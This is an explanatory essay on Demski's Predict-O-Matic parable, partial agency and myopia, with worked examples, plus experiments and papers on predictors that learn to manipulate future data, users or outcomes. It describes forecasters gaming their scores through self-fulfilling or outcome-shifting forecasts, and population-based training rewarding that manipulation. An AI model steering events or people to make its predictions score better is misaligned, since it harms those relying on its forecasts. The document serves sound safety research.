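# Abram Demski's "Parable of Predict-O-Matic" and whether trained predictors steer the world

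## The story and the idea of partial agency

"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is a short story by Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Demski published it on 15 October 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many of the field's ideas first appeared (GreaterWrong, 2019). Its characters argue about how a company's forecasting machine will behave once so many people use it that its answers shape events. The machine might give up accuracy on one answer to make later ones easier, or give a forecast that comes true because people believe it. It might also come to pursue accuracy as a goal, and change the world to make its forecasts accurate.

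The story is the second of six posts in Demski's series *Partial Agency* (2019). In the series, Demski asks how a process can train a system to make its beliefs match the world without also training it to change the world to match its beliefs. "Partial agency" is his term for optimizing through some channels of influence while leaving others unused.

### How training shapes a predictor

A predictor is a system that developers train to make forecasts that match what they later observe. Training lowers the loss, a number that for a predictor measures how far its forecasts were from the outcomes. A common choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry.

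Gradient descent makes small changes to a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, called weights in a neural network), each in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Suppose a forecaster has a single parameter w, which the S-shaped logistic function turns into a probability of rain p. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The slope of the log loss with respect to w is then p − y, so a training step of size η changes w by η(y − p). After a forecast of 0.8 and a dry day, w falls by 0.8η, and the forecast for the next similar day is lower. The formula takes y as given and has no term for the possibility that the forecast helped cause it.

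That omission is harmless in offline learning, because the developers collected the dataset beforehand and no forecast made during training can alter it. In online learning, the data arrive while the system is in use, and people who acted on earlier forecasts may have affected the data. On a fixed dataset, a small enough gradient step is mathematically guaranteed to improve the model on average. In a follow-up two days after the story, Demski wrote that an online step may not improve anything even in expectation, because it amounts to a prediction that the future will resemble the past. The machine in the story learns online, by something close to gradient descent.

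### What the characters argue

An intern starts the dispute by arguing that several forecasts could each come true if the machine announced them. The machine will therefore have to choose among them somehow, the intern says, and in doing so it will choose which future happens. For example, either of two forecasts of next year's fashionable colour might come true if enough shops heard it and stocked up on that colour.

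An engineer is less sure that the machine could even represent such a choice. Its internal model holds probabilities of events, and its answer to a question is not really separate from the observation it expects. Asking for the probability of the observation given the prediction would therefore be like asking for the probability of an event given that same event, which is always one. On this reading, the model would assign probability one to every candidate forecast, so it could not distinguish a forecast that would still be accurate once published from one that would not.

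The mathematician looks at the training procedure instead. Training only moves the machine's outputs toward what people have observed in the past. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward, is more strategic. Nothing in the machine's training searches for forecasts that make themselves true, so its outputs might settle on one, but they might equally cycle or drift forever. In the follow-up, Demski largely sided with the mathematician about ordinary learning algorithms. The intern's picture does fit one theoretical scheme, logical induction, which finds self-consistent forecasts through an exhaustive search that takes a great deal of computation.

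The economist first compares the learning algorithm to a decision market, where traders bet on how things would turn out under each available option and someone then takes the option that the prices favour, so the prices help determine what happens. Later the economist prefers the comparison with a prediction market, where traders bet only on what will happen and profit by being closer than the others. Even there, a trader who can influence events profits most by causing something that nobody else expected. Demski afterwards called this part of the story "rather loose", because the economist introduces a new model without answering the other characters' points.

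The engineer makes an even stranger suggestion to the boss, that the machine might maximize prediction error, because minimizing it in one direction means maximizing it in the other. Demski explained that this was a speculative conjecture he had thought of while writing. Within the story, he thought of the engineer as simplifying for the boss and making "wild but impressive sounding conjectures".

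The story ends without settling which character is right. Demski wrote that he partly intended the ending to mean that "no one got it right, because this stuff is very complicated". Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had pointed out to him that all the characters discuss what the machine would do after unlimited training and ignore which kinds of model the training process reaches most easily along the way. Demski agreed, and said the ending alludes to this point.

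Demski chose fiction partly because characters can state a view confidently, without the caveats an author would need to add. The story keeps returning to whether things will turn out well, but Demski himself wanted to understand how such a system would behave. He thought that systems guaranteed to ignore their long-run influence would be good for some purposes, and that systems guaranteed to use it would be good for others. The parable is therefore not his verdict that predictors are dangerous, or that they are safe.

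### Three names for one pattern

The first post of the series, Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), begins with a pattern that already had three names. Hubinger had been calling it "myopia", Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, had been calling it "stop-gradients", and Demski himself had been calling it "directionality". Demski chose the loose label "partial agency" so that readers would not think he meant one of the better-defined versions. In the last post, he wrote that the discussion owed a lot to both Garrabrant and Hubinger.

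A stop-gradient is a rule that lets training adjust a system through one route of influence and treats another route as fixed. Demski illustrates it with the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. He writes the condition as

a∗ = argmaxₐ f(a, a∗)

where a is a player's strategy, possibly a random mixture of moves, and f is the payoff. Strategy enters the payoff twice. The first argument stands for the direct effects of what the player does. The second stands for the fact that the other players know the strategy and respond to it. The equilibrium player picks the best a for the first slot while holding the second fixed, and the equation then requires the two to agree.

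The game of chicken, which Demski mentions, shows what this leaves out. Two drivers head toward each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Suppose that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves scores 1 and the other loses 1, that both score 0 if both swerve, and that each loses 10 in a crash. In the equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each goes straight one time in ten. Both moves then average −0.1, so neither driver has a reason to change. But if the opponent knows how often a driver goes straight and responds to it, going straight slightly more than one time in ten makes swerving the opponent's best reply, and a driver who always goes straight scores 1 in every round. Finding that strategy requires maximizing f(a, a) with both slots varying together, but the stop-gradient follows only the slope through the first slot.

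"Myopia" is the same behaviour over time. If training repeats the game but rewards each round only for its own result, it produces a driver who plays every round as if it were the only one, even though a reputation for going straight would bring better results in the long run. A myopic predictor optimizes each answer for its own score and ignores its effect on later scores.

"Directionality" comes from the case that matters most for the parable. When beliefs and reality disagree, a learner is supposed to change its beliefs, but a loss measures only the gap between the two, which changing reality could also close. To show how training closes the gap from only one side, Demski writes the loss as l(w, w∗), where the model's weights appear twice, as the strategy did in the game. Suppose that Monday's forecast affects the events that Tuesday's forecast is about. The weights then influence Tuesday's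 loss through a "legitimate" channel, the quality of Tuesday's forecast, and an "illegitimate" one, the effect of Monday's forecast on Tuesday's events. On Tuesday, gradient descent computes how the loss would have changed if Tuesday's forecast had been different and Tuesday's events the same, so it gives Monday's forecast no credit for making those events easier to predict. Demski writes that the algorithm may be "leaving money on the table" in terms of accuracy, but that this is the desired result for a predictor.

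The three names do not mean quite the same thing. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, objected in the comments that a model might leave future questions alone and still tamper with the current one, for instance by overwriting the stored answer that determines its score. Demski accepted the point. A system that only fits its beliefs to the world must be myopic, but a myopic system can also change the world to fit its beliefs. This matters for the rest of the subject because a myopic system can still make self-fulfilling forecasts, which score well on the current question without depending on later ones.

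Demski raised a further difficulty with the two-channel picture in his follow-up to the story. If the machine can affect the world only through its forecasts, the legitimate and illegitimate channels both pass through those forecasts. On paper, one can separate a forecast's effect on the score with events held fixed from its effect on the score through changing events, but the machine has only a single output. Demski ended that discussion by saying that he did not particularly trust his own reasoning in it.

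### Why would selection stop halfway?

Full agency is the idealized opposite of partial agency: a system that uses every channel of influence it has to get a better result. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on *Partial Agency*, described a hypothetical way to produce it. An algorithm outside the universe would simulate all of history with the agent in it, add up the reward at the end, improve the agent, and repeat until no improvement remained. This process would count every effect of every action, however indirect, whereas real learning happens inside history and has to work from fragments of it.

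Demski applies the contrast between partial and full agency well beyond prediction. An agent that cares little about the future is more partial than a patient one, and a patient trader can take all of the impatient agent's money through deals that each look attractive to it at the time. People who dislike how the world is generally try to change it rather than their preferences, though changing either would remove the mismatch. An AI system that respects its off switch also leaves a channel of influence unused. The examples vary widely, and Demski concedes that the division is crude and the concept "probably confused".

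Demski uses the term "partial agency paradox" for the puzzle of why partial agency exists at all. Evolution, a market or a training algorithm could easily drive a system toward a higher score, but it is much harder to see how any of them could limit the system to approved ways of raising it. If the selection process cannot detect the other ways, it cannot penalize them, and a competitor that uses them should eventually do better. Demski had earlier assumed that full agency would emerge in the long run and that attempts to engineer anything less would fail.

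Demski's tentative answer is that selection processes encourage partial agency by default, so nobody has to build a full optimizer and then carefully balance its incentives to make it indifferent to certain channels of influence. Learning requires doing roughly the same thing repeatedly and getting feedback each time, and that feedback tends not to count influence that carries across repetitions. He knew of no learning setup that rewarded full agency, though he did not claim that none could exist.

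Shah's explanation was similar but emphasized a statistical assumption. Learning algorithms usually treat data points as independent draws from one source, so they cannot represent the first answer influencing the second question. Demski at first agreed but later called the assumption "a red herring". He thought his argument also held for idealized learners that do not make the assumption, in which rival hypotheses benefit from a manipulation without making the sacrifices it requires. Shah replied that he too had meant independence only as an especially clean case.

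Shah also doubted that belief needed a special theory. He argued that nobody wants to minimize the gap between belief and reality for its own sake. In his view, people want accurate beliefs in order to achieve other things, and this distinction between means and ends already explains why they do not rearrange the world to suit their forecasts. The explanation works reasonably well for people but less well for a trained predictor. Demski seems right to reply that machine learning designers make accuracy the final objective, so there is no further purpose by which to judge when its pursuit has gone too far.

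Hubinger's objection is harder to dismiss. He suggested that a fully agentic model may be simpler than a partially agentic one, and that training may favour simple models. Demski replied that manipulative models eventually lose if training penalizes manipulation, but he granted that their simplicity might make them common in practice. His default therefore describes where training leads if it runs long enough, and real training runs stop well short of that point.

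### Learning to predict and learning to act

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) gives the fullest treatment of the mathematician's contrast between prediction and reinforcement learning. Credit assignment is the problem of working out from a result which parts of a strategy should change, and in which direction. Demski argues that a predictor gets the answer "for free". A forecaster that gave an 80% chance of rain and then saw a dry day can tell which forecast was wrong and that a lower number would have been better. It can also calculate the loss for every other number it could have given, because the outcome fixes them all.

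A system learning to act gets much less information. The critical action may come at step 12 and the payoff at step 32, with nothing to indicate that one led to the other. Even when the connection is clear, the system gets feedback only on the action it took. If a navigation program sends a driver down a road and records a trip of 40 minutes, it has no record of how long the other roads would have taken, so that trip alone doesn't show whether the program should recommend the road more or less often.

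Designers have ways around this. Policy-gradient methods push the system toward whatever it did, in proportion to the reward that followed, on the assumption that mistakes will cancel out over many repetitions. According to Demski, this makes the learning signal far noisier and requires the system to keep returning to similar situations. Actor-critic methods train one component, the critic, to predict future reward. They use its predictions to judge whether an action by the other component, the actor, made things better or worse, so learning to act depends on learning to predict.

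Demski then speculates that if learning to act always needs a predictive model, and such models always bring some form of myopia, then no learning scheme rewards full agency. He does not give this a high probability, and he notes that evolution is an exception to the first premise, because it selects behaviour directly by reproductive success, without a predictive model. However, an organism cannot learn that way within its own lifetime.

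The Predict-O-Matic's free feedback depends on its predictions not affecting the outcome, which stops being true in the story. A dry day shows what a forecaster should have said only if the day would have been dry whatever the forecast. Once people act on forecasts, the outcome shows only what followed the forecast they heard, not what would have followed a different one. The predictor then lacks the same information as the navigation program, but its training rule still treats the observed outcome as the right answer.

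## Influencing later questions: when competition stops manipulation and when it rewards it

Suppose a city's drivers all rely on one traffic forecaster. On Monday it predicts a far worse jam than the evidence supports. Many drivers then work from home on Tuesday, so the roads are empty and easy to predict. The forecaster scores badly on Monday and very well on Tuesday. If Tuesday's gain is larger than Monday's loss, a process that selected only for total score would favour the exaggeration. Whether real training favours it depends on which part of the system is credited with Tuesday's score.

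### How undercutting works

In *Partial Agency*, Demski treats a neural network as a collection of overlapping patterns of weights that each contribute to the answers. On Monday, the pattern that exaggerates the jam raises the loss, so gradient descent weakens it. On Tuesday, gradient descent strengthens any patterns that forecast empty roads, whether or not they helped to empty them.

The manipulation could still survive by luck. If the weights that exaggerate on Monday also happen to produce the correct forecast on Tuesday, Tuesday's reinforcement might outweigh Monday's penalty. Demski considers this fragile, because other patterns can forecast empty roads just as well and will take a share of the reinforcement. He compares them to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without incurring the penalty for it. This process, called undercutting, lets a rival strategy displace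 the manipulator.

As a made-up example, suppose a pattern loses 0.2 units of strength on Monday by exaggerating, and the easy question on Tuesday adds 1 unit. A manipulator with no rivals gains 0.8 overall. If ten patterns share Tuesday's unit equally, each gets 0.1, so the manipulator loses 0.1 overall while the other nine gain. Over many repetitions the manipulator fades away, even though the network as a whole would have scored better by keeping it. Real gradients do not divide a fixed budget like this. Demski offered the argument as a rough intuition and asked whether anyone could formalize it.

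The argument holds only if there are rivals that can take advantage of the easier question. Demski noted that an inner optimizer (a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal) might have few such rivals, because nothing else in the network would know enough to exploit its strategy.

### Does the argument need independent data?

Shah's explanation is that learning algorithms treat data points as independent, so what training rewards depends on how much one data point covers. In supervised learning, a system learns from questions paired with correct answers. Each pair is one data point, so training never rewards an answer for its effect on the next question. In reinforcement learning, a data point is an episode, a stretch of activity that the designers score together. Training can therefore reward a system for doing worse at one point in order to do better later in the same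 episode, but not in order to do better in a later episode.

Demski's reply relied on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer could carry out in full. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and initially gives shorter ones more weight. After each observation, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to what happened. The programs can describe any dependence between one observation and the next, so the method does not assume independent data.

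An honest rival can still undercut a manipulative program that starts with far more weight. Suppose the manipulator starts with 99 times the rival's weight, so the published forecast is almost entirely its own. Each Monday, it gives a probability of 0.4 to what happens, and the rival gives 0.8. Each Tuesday, the manipulation has made the question easy, and both give 0.99. The manipulator's weight relative to the rival's halves every Monday and doesn't change on Tuesdays. After seven weeks the rival has more weight, and before long the manipulator has too little to shift the published forecast.

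According to Demski, this happens because Solomonoff induction scores a program on its own predictions, regardless of how much it influenced the published prediction. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, has to keep track of which action the system took. The example also suggests how much Hubinger's worry about simple manipulative models matters here. A simpler program starts with more weight, but doubling that head start delays its defeat by only one more pair of days. Its defeat could still take a long time if the sacrifices are small or rare.

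### A formal definition of myopia

In a later post of the series, Demski defined myopia using the weight fₙ(i) that reward i gets in decision n. Under absolute myopia, fₙ(n) = 1 and fₙ(i) = 0 for every other i, so a predictor making daily forecasts would choose each one only for that day's score. More generally, Demski called an objective myopic if no single list of weights could serve for every decision.

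The definition requires different decisions to give the same reward different weights, so discounting later rewards is not enough to meet it. If every decision gives reward i a weight of 0.9ⁱ, later rewards count for less, but each reward has the same weight in every decision. For an absolutely myopic forecaster, the exaggeration is a pure loss by Monday's weights but a pure gain by Tuesday's. Demski compared this to a game in which each decision is a separate player. A small sacrifice on every question might raise the score on all of them, but no player benefits from its own sacrifice.

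Absolute myopia still allows self-fulfilling forecasts, because they increase reward i = n, which has weight 1. The definition also doesn't specify how a learner compares its candidates with one another, and that comparison can make competition cause manipulation instead of preventing it.

### When competition rewards surprise

A Bayesian learner with a fixed set of hypotheses updates their weights as Solomonoff induction does, and its forecast is the weighted average of their forecasts. In the last post of the series, Demski asked what happens if the hypotheses can influence events. He imagined a system whose hypotheses can write to diagnostic logs that people read. One hypothesis might print stock tips in the logs, and readers might act on them.

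Suppose hypotheses A and B each start with a weight of 0.5, and A prints a message that makes an event easy to predict. If both give that event a probability of 0.99, their weights stay at 0.5. The message helps the system, but A gains no weight. Now suppose the message instead causes an event to which A gave 0.9 and B gave 0.1. The odds become nine to one in A's favor, so A's weight rises to 0.9. The combined forecast for that event was only 0.5, so the system's log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.01 for the easy event. Bayes' rule therefore gives A more weight for the manipulation that makes the system's forecast worse.

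Demski compared this to natural selection, which favours genes that do better than their rivals even if the whole species suffers. A gene that made the air harder to breathe for everyone, but slightly less so for its carriers, would spread. Similarly, hypotheses that cause events they can predict but the rest of the system does not expect would come to dominate it.

A single hypothesis that causes surprising events and predicts them well can do only limited damage. Once it has most of the weight, the combined forecast follows it and the events stop being surprising. In general, a Bayesian learner's total log loss never exceeds that of any single hypothesis by more than −ln(w), where w is that hypothesis's starting weight. This limit is 0.69 in the example. Lasting harm would require either many hypotheses that take turns causing events the others predict badly, or one that makes events hard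 for itself to predict but even harder for the others. The second case is closer to the gene that spoils the air.

The economist in the story made the same point about prediction markets. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 10 cents, a trader who buys it and then causes the event makes 90 cents. A trader who ensures an event already trading at 99 cents makes only 1 cent. Demski's extreme example is a market on the lifespans of public figures, which would in effect pay for assassinations, because a death is easier to cause than to predict. His Bayesian example also doesn't need the log. If people act on the forecasts themselves, hypotheses can compete through the consequences of those actions, although Demski thought the results would be "more muddy".

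Demski was cautious about applying this to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts one model instead of weighing many against each other. Random variation in training moves the weights, which is a little like sampling many nearby models. Some researchers also think a large network works like a collection of smaller ones, and that training strengthens the best of them. But Demski called these cases only "moderately analogous". He also showed that when gradient descent doesn't account for one of the ways a network affects its own loss, the weights may cycle forever without optimizing anything.

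The same caution applies to the undercutting argument, which also involves rivals inside one network. But even without rivals, gradient descent would not credit Monday's forecast for its effect on Tuesday's events.

### A test with simple predictors

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this directly in an early experiment, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied systems that could improve their scores by changing the data they would later face. Their "unit tests" were environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly find the manipulation if its training rewarded it.

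In the supervised test, the predictor has no inputs and forecasts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so the best forecast for the current step is zero for each. But if the forecast for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly zero at the next step. The loss is the squared error, so forecasting zero for both numbers gives an expected loss of 1 on each, or 2 in total. Raising the forecast for B to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to that step's loss and removes a loss of 1 from the next step. A predictor that does this at every step has an average loss of about 1.25.

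Plain gradient descent does not learn to manipulate. At each step, the gradient of the expected loss pulls the forecast for B back toward zero, and it has no term for the forecast's effect on the next value of A. Krueger and colleagues found that such learners "almost never" manipulated, even though doing so would have cut their average loss by more than a third.

Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Each learner still used gradient descent on the current step's loss, and selection used only the loss on the last step of each interval. With large populations, the learners often failed the test by keeping the forecast for B high. The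 paper plots those forecasts but doesn't give a single failure rate. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner for selection to copy, and with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent.

Selection favoured the manipulation even when it happened after every step, not just when it looked at results over a long period. A learner whose forecast for B is high now probably had a high forecast for B a moment ago too, so A is probably already easy for it. Selection then copies the learner because of a benefit that came from its earlier forecast.

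Krueger and colleagues separated these two explanations in a second test, a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. An ordinary policy-gradient learner that ignores future rewards learns to defect. When they added an outer layer of training that maximized total reward, the agents sometimes cooperated, but only if that total covered more than one round. This showed that a longer horizon alone can be enough to make agents cooperate.

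The correlation alone can also be enough. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, had no outer layer here and ignored future rewards, but in 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. Its estimates are averages of past rewards, and an agent that has mostly cooperated makes most of its cooperative moves just after other cooperative moves, when rewards are higher. The agents started in a cooperative state, with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, every agent learned to defect.

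Population-based training can reward manipulation without contradicting the undercutting argument, which applies when predictors share a world. In a shared world, a manipulator makes the next question easier for the whole population, so it gains nothing on its rivals. In the unit tests, each learner had its own copy of the environment, so its rivals could not use the easier questions it created. A commenter on *Partial Agency* had suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which also copy successful candidates, would tend to produce non-myopic models, but later withdrew the suggestion.

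### Taking away the private benefit

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. At each step, every learner makes its forecast in one copy and then moves to the next. In the supervised test, a learner that takes the extra loss of 0.25 leaves the easy A for the next learner to arrive. That rival's loss falls by 1, so the manipulator becomes less likely to be among the best 20%. If there are more copies than steps between selections, selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has changed.

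Context swapping reduced manipulation to nearly the level of plain gradient descent in both unit tests, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. It worked less well for small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, the agents in the game still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In these results, as in Demski's examples, competition removes a manipulation when rivals share its benefit and rewards it when the manipulator keeps the benefit or the manipulation harms the rivals. If the developers of a real Predict-O-Matic score all candidate models on the same public events, any candidate can benefit when one of them makes a question easier. If they instead give each candidate its own group of users and keep the one with the best later scores, each group works like a private copy of the environment, and a candidate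 that makes its own users more predictable has an advantage.

Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping in a crude simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article, but it failed there. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender learned to predict clicks, so it could do better either by predicting more accurately or by ending up with more predictable users. In 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. At the same level of accuracy, it caused less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60% and more when accuracy was above that.

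Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The authors attribute this to the copies drifting apart, which means a recommender suited to one audience may be wrong for the next. Swapping works when the copies are interchangeable, which they no longer are once each audience has adapted to its own recommender. Because the designers built influence on users into the simulation, it shows that a selection method can amplify such influence, but not how large the effect is on real news sites.

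### Outer loops and language models

Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, used these experiments to distinguish two meanings of "episode". Developers may call one game or one conversation an episode because it is a natural unit. But myopia depends on the period over which training directly penalizes a model for failing to optimize, and this can be longer. If developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they put some pressure on the agents to sacrifice earlier games. Carlsmith added that such outer loops may push much more weakly than gradient descent. Researchers also create an outer loop when they try several algorithms and keep the one that works best, but he thought its effect was probably small enough to ignore. The experiments with frequent selection and large populations are therefore closer to a worst case than to ordinary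 practice.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the unit tests in 2025 or 2026, and it is not obvious how to run them on a language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the researchers behind the tests, discusses this problem. The tests evaluate learning algorithms, whereas an already trained language model must first be told its goal. If a prompt explains the game and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating people who plan ahead. The paper favors training the model further on the game, rewarding only the current move, and would treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous.

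An experiment from 2022 shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Murphy and Megan tested whether language models accept a worse prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) to score better on the rest of the text. They gave models more than 1,000 prompts asking for a random choice between options, usually one toxic and one harmless. Three of four models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on whole responses leaned away from the letter that stood for the toxic option. Murphy and Megan later realized that this did not settle the question. The letter itself is neutral, so avoiding it could be a sign of planning ahead, but a myopic model could do the same if it had learned to avoid letters printed next to toxic text.

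More recently, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* discussed when training would penalize a model for helping its later selves. The post offers an argument, not an experiment. In its example, several copies of a model work on shared code, and each is scored on its own part. A copy that neglects its part to help the others gets a lower score, so training weakens the habit. If episodes never interact, the habit doesn't lower the score and may survive. The post judged that current training mostly lacked such interactions but that they would become more common. Competition of this kind can only remove a tendency that shows up in behaviour during training and lowers the score there.

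Designers can also make a system myopic on purpose. *MONA* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that gives an action no credit for later rewards. The foresight needed for long tasks comes instead from an overseer, whose approval of each step doesn't depend on how that step turns out in the real world. An action that secretly makes later rewards easier to obtain therefore earns nothing from them, though it could still earn approval if the overseer misjudges it.

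## Forecasts that make themselves true

The manipulations described so far improve the predictor's score on a later question. A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Myopia does not prevent this, because the change improves that same forecast's score. Undercutting removes wrong forecasts, but no rival can outscore a forecast that has made itself correct.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) collects cases from banking and medicine. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the forecast then counts as correct when the patient dies. Forecasts can also make themselves false. A warning that a discharged patient will soon return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps the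 patient out.

### The honest forecast and the best score

Suppose a widely read forecaster gives a probability p that a music festival will sell out. Some readers buy tickets sooner if they expect a sell-out, so the festival sells out with probability

q = 0.3 + 0.5p

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so it must satisfy p = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only solution is p = 0.6.

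Now score the forecaster by squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the festival sells out and p² if it does not. The expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

Replacing q with 0.3 + 0.5p gives 0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p − p² + p², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p. The error therefore falls as the forecast rises. It is 0.24 at the fixed point and 0.20 for a forecast of 1, even though the festival then sells out only 80% of the time.

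The expected error also equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is.

| Forecast p | Chance of selling out q | Error from being wrong | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

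Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 to the expected error because the forecast no longer matches the event's chance, but it removes 0.08 by making the event more predictable. If the chance were 0.2 + 0.5p instead, the fixed point would be 0.4, but the best forecast would be 0, because the expected error would be 0.2 + 0.1p. In both cases the score rewards pushing the event's chance away from even odds, whether or not anyone wants the event to happen.

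The problem remains under log loss. A forecast of 1 would have infinite loss if any tickets remained unsold, so the best forecast is about 0.82. With that forecast, the festival sells out about 71% of the time.

### Why ordinary training settles at 0.6

Gradient descent uses only part of this calculation. It takes the outcome y as given and computes the slope of (p − y)², which is 2(p − y). The average of y is q, so the average slope is 2(p − q) = 2(p − 0.3 − 0.5p) = p − 0.6. Training therefore pushes the forecast toward 0.6 from either side. With small steps, the forecast settles near 0.6 and fluctuates slightly because outcomes are random.

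Training leaves out the part of the slope that comes from the forecast's effect on the event. Raising p raises q by half as much, and the error changes by 1 − 2p for each unit of q, so this indirect slope is 0.5(1 − 2p), or 0.5 − p. Adding it to the direct slope, p − 0.6, gives a full slope of −0.1. Training stops at 0.6, where the direct slope is zero, even though a higher forecast would reduce the error further.

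Complete retraining leads to the same fixed point. If developers fit each new forecast to the results of the last one, a forecast of 1 leads to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. Treutlein and Hudson made the general argument in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues developed it formally in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They suggest that such training could be safer, because the forecasts are honest and nothing optimizes the choice between fixed points.

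A predictor could still come to exploit the indirect slope. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists several ways this might happen, including a trained model that searches for the forecast with the best expected score and selection methods such as population-based training. If each forecaster in the population had its own festival and audience, a forecast of 1 would have an error 0.04 lower than a forecast of 0.6. If they shared one festival and the public heard only the forecast of 1, a rival that privately forecast 0.8 would do better, with an error of 0.16. If the public heard a forecast of 0.6 instead, no rival could beat it.

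### Several fixed points, or none

Suppose a town follows a forecast of the probability that its new bus line will survive the year. If the forecast is below 0.5, passengers and the council give up on the line, and it survives with probability 0.05. Otherwise it survives with probability 0.7. Both 0.05 and 0.7 are fixed points, meaning that either forecast would be correct once announced. Their expected squared errors are 0.0475 and 0.21. A predictor that maximizes its expected score therefore announces 0.05, because the outcome is easier to predict when the line is likely to fail. The forecast is honest, but announcing it gives the line a 0.95 chance of failing instead of 0.3.

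An ordinary learner makes no such comparison. Its forecasts drift to 0.05 if the first one is below 0.5, and to 0.7 if it is above. A run of unusual outcomes could push the forecast across 0.5, but this is unlikely if the learner takes small steps and starts well away from that value.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother example, in which a newspaper's forecast of a bank run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast slightly above 0.6 makes the chance of a run slightly higher than the forecast, so a learner moves away from 0.6 and ends at 0.1 or 0.9. Both of these forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09. Under their formula, however, forecasting a run with certainty gives the lowest expected error, 0.054, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%.

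Sometimes people react to forecasts in a way that makes every possible forecast wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 0.5. In this simplified model, distancing always keeps cases few, and cases are always many without it. A forecast above 0.5 therefore prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 0.5 or below allows it. If the predictor is completely retrained after each outcome, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. If it is trained in small gradient steps, each step raises a forecast that is at or below 0.5 and lowers one that is above, so the forecast hovers around 0.5 with a squared error of about 0.25 each time.

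This depends on the government's sudden switch. If the chance of the event changes continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, a forecast that matches the resulting chance, though retraining may not find it. For example, if a forecast of p makes the chance 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 is correct. Complete retraining that starts from 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, while small gradient steps would reach 0.5.

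The mathematician in the parable was therefore right about ordinary learning, which doesn't compare possible futures, whether its forecasts settle, alternate or hover. The intern was right that several forecasts could each come true, but in ordinary training the starting point, rather than the score, determines which one the predictor reaches. The intern's account is closer to how a score-maximizer behaves, but it understates the problem, because in the festival example the maximizer passes over the only forecast that would have been accurate.

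### Explicit search and accidental search

Logical induction differs from ordinary learning because it looks for a fixed point before it outputs any probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a market with simulated traders. Each day it calculates how the traders' combined strategy would respond to different prices, and looks for prices at which that strategy would make no trades except purchases at almost $1 and sales at almost $0, which can gain very little. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the strategy responds continuously to prices.

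For the festival, a similar search would solve p = 0.3 + 0.5p and publish 0.6 the first time, but it would need information about how readers react. An ordinary learner reaches 0.6 without that information, by publishing forecasts and observing what happens. For the bus line, an explicit search could find both 0.05 and 0.7, and would then need a rule for choosing between them. The designers could design it to favor the future in which the buses run.

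Demski discussed this difference in comments on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* by John_Maxwell (2019). He thought explicit search gives designers "handles" on which forecasts come true, and forces them to deal with the choice. But he thought the line between explicit and implicit search was blurry. His example was a person who often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. At first the machine describes the person's habits. Hearing the forecasts makes those habits slightly more regular, and the machine learns the more regular pattern.

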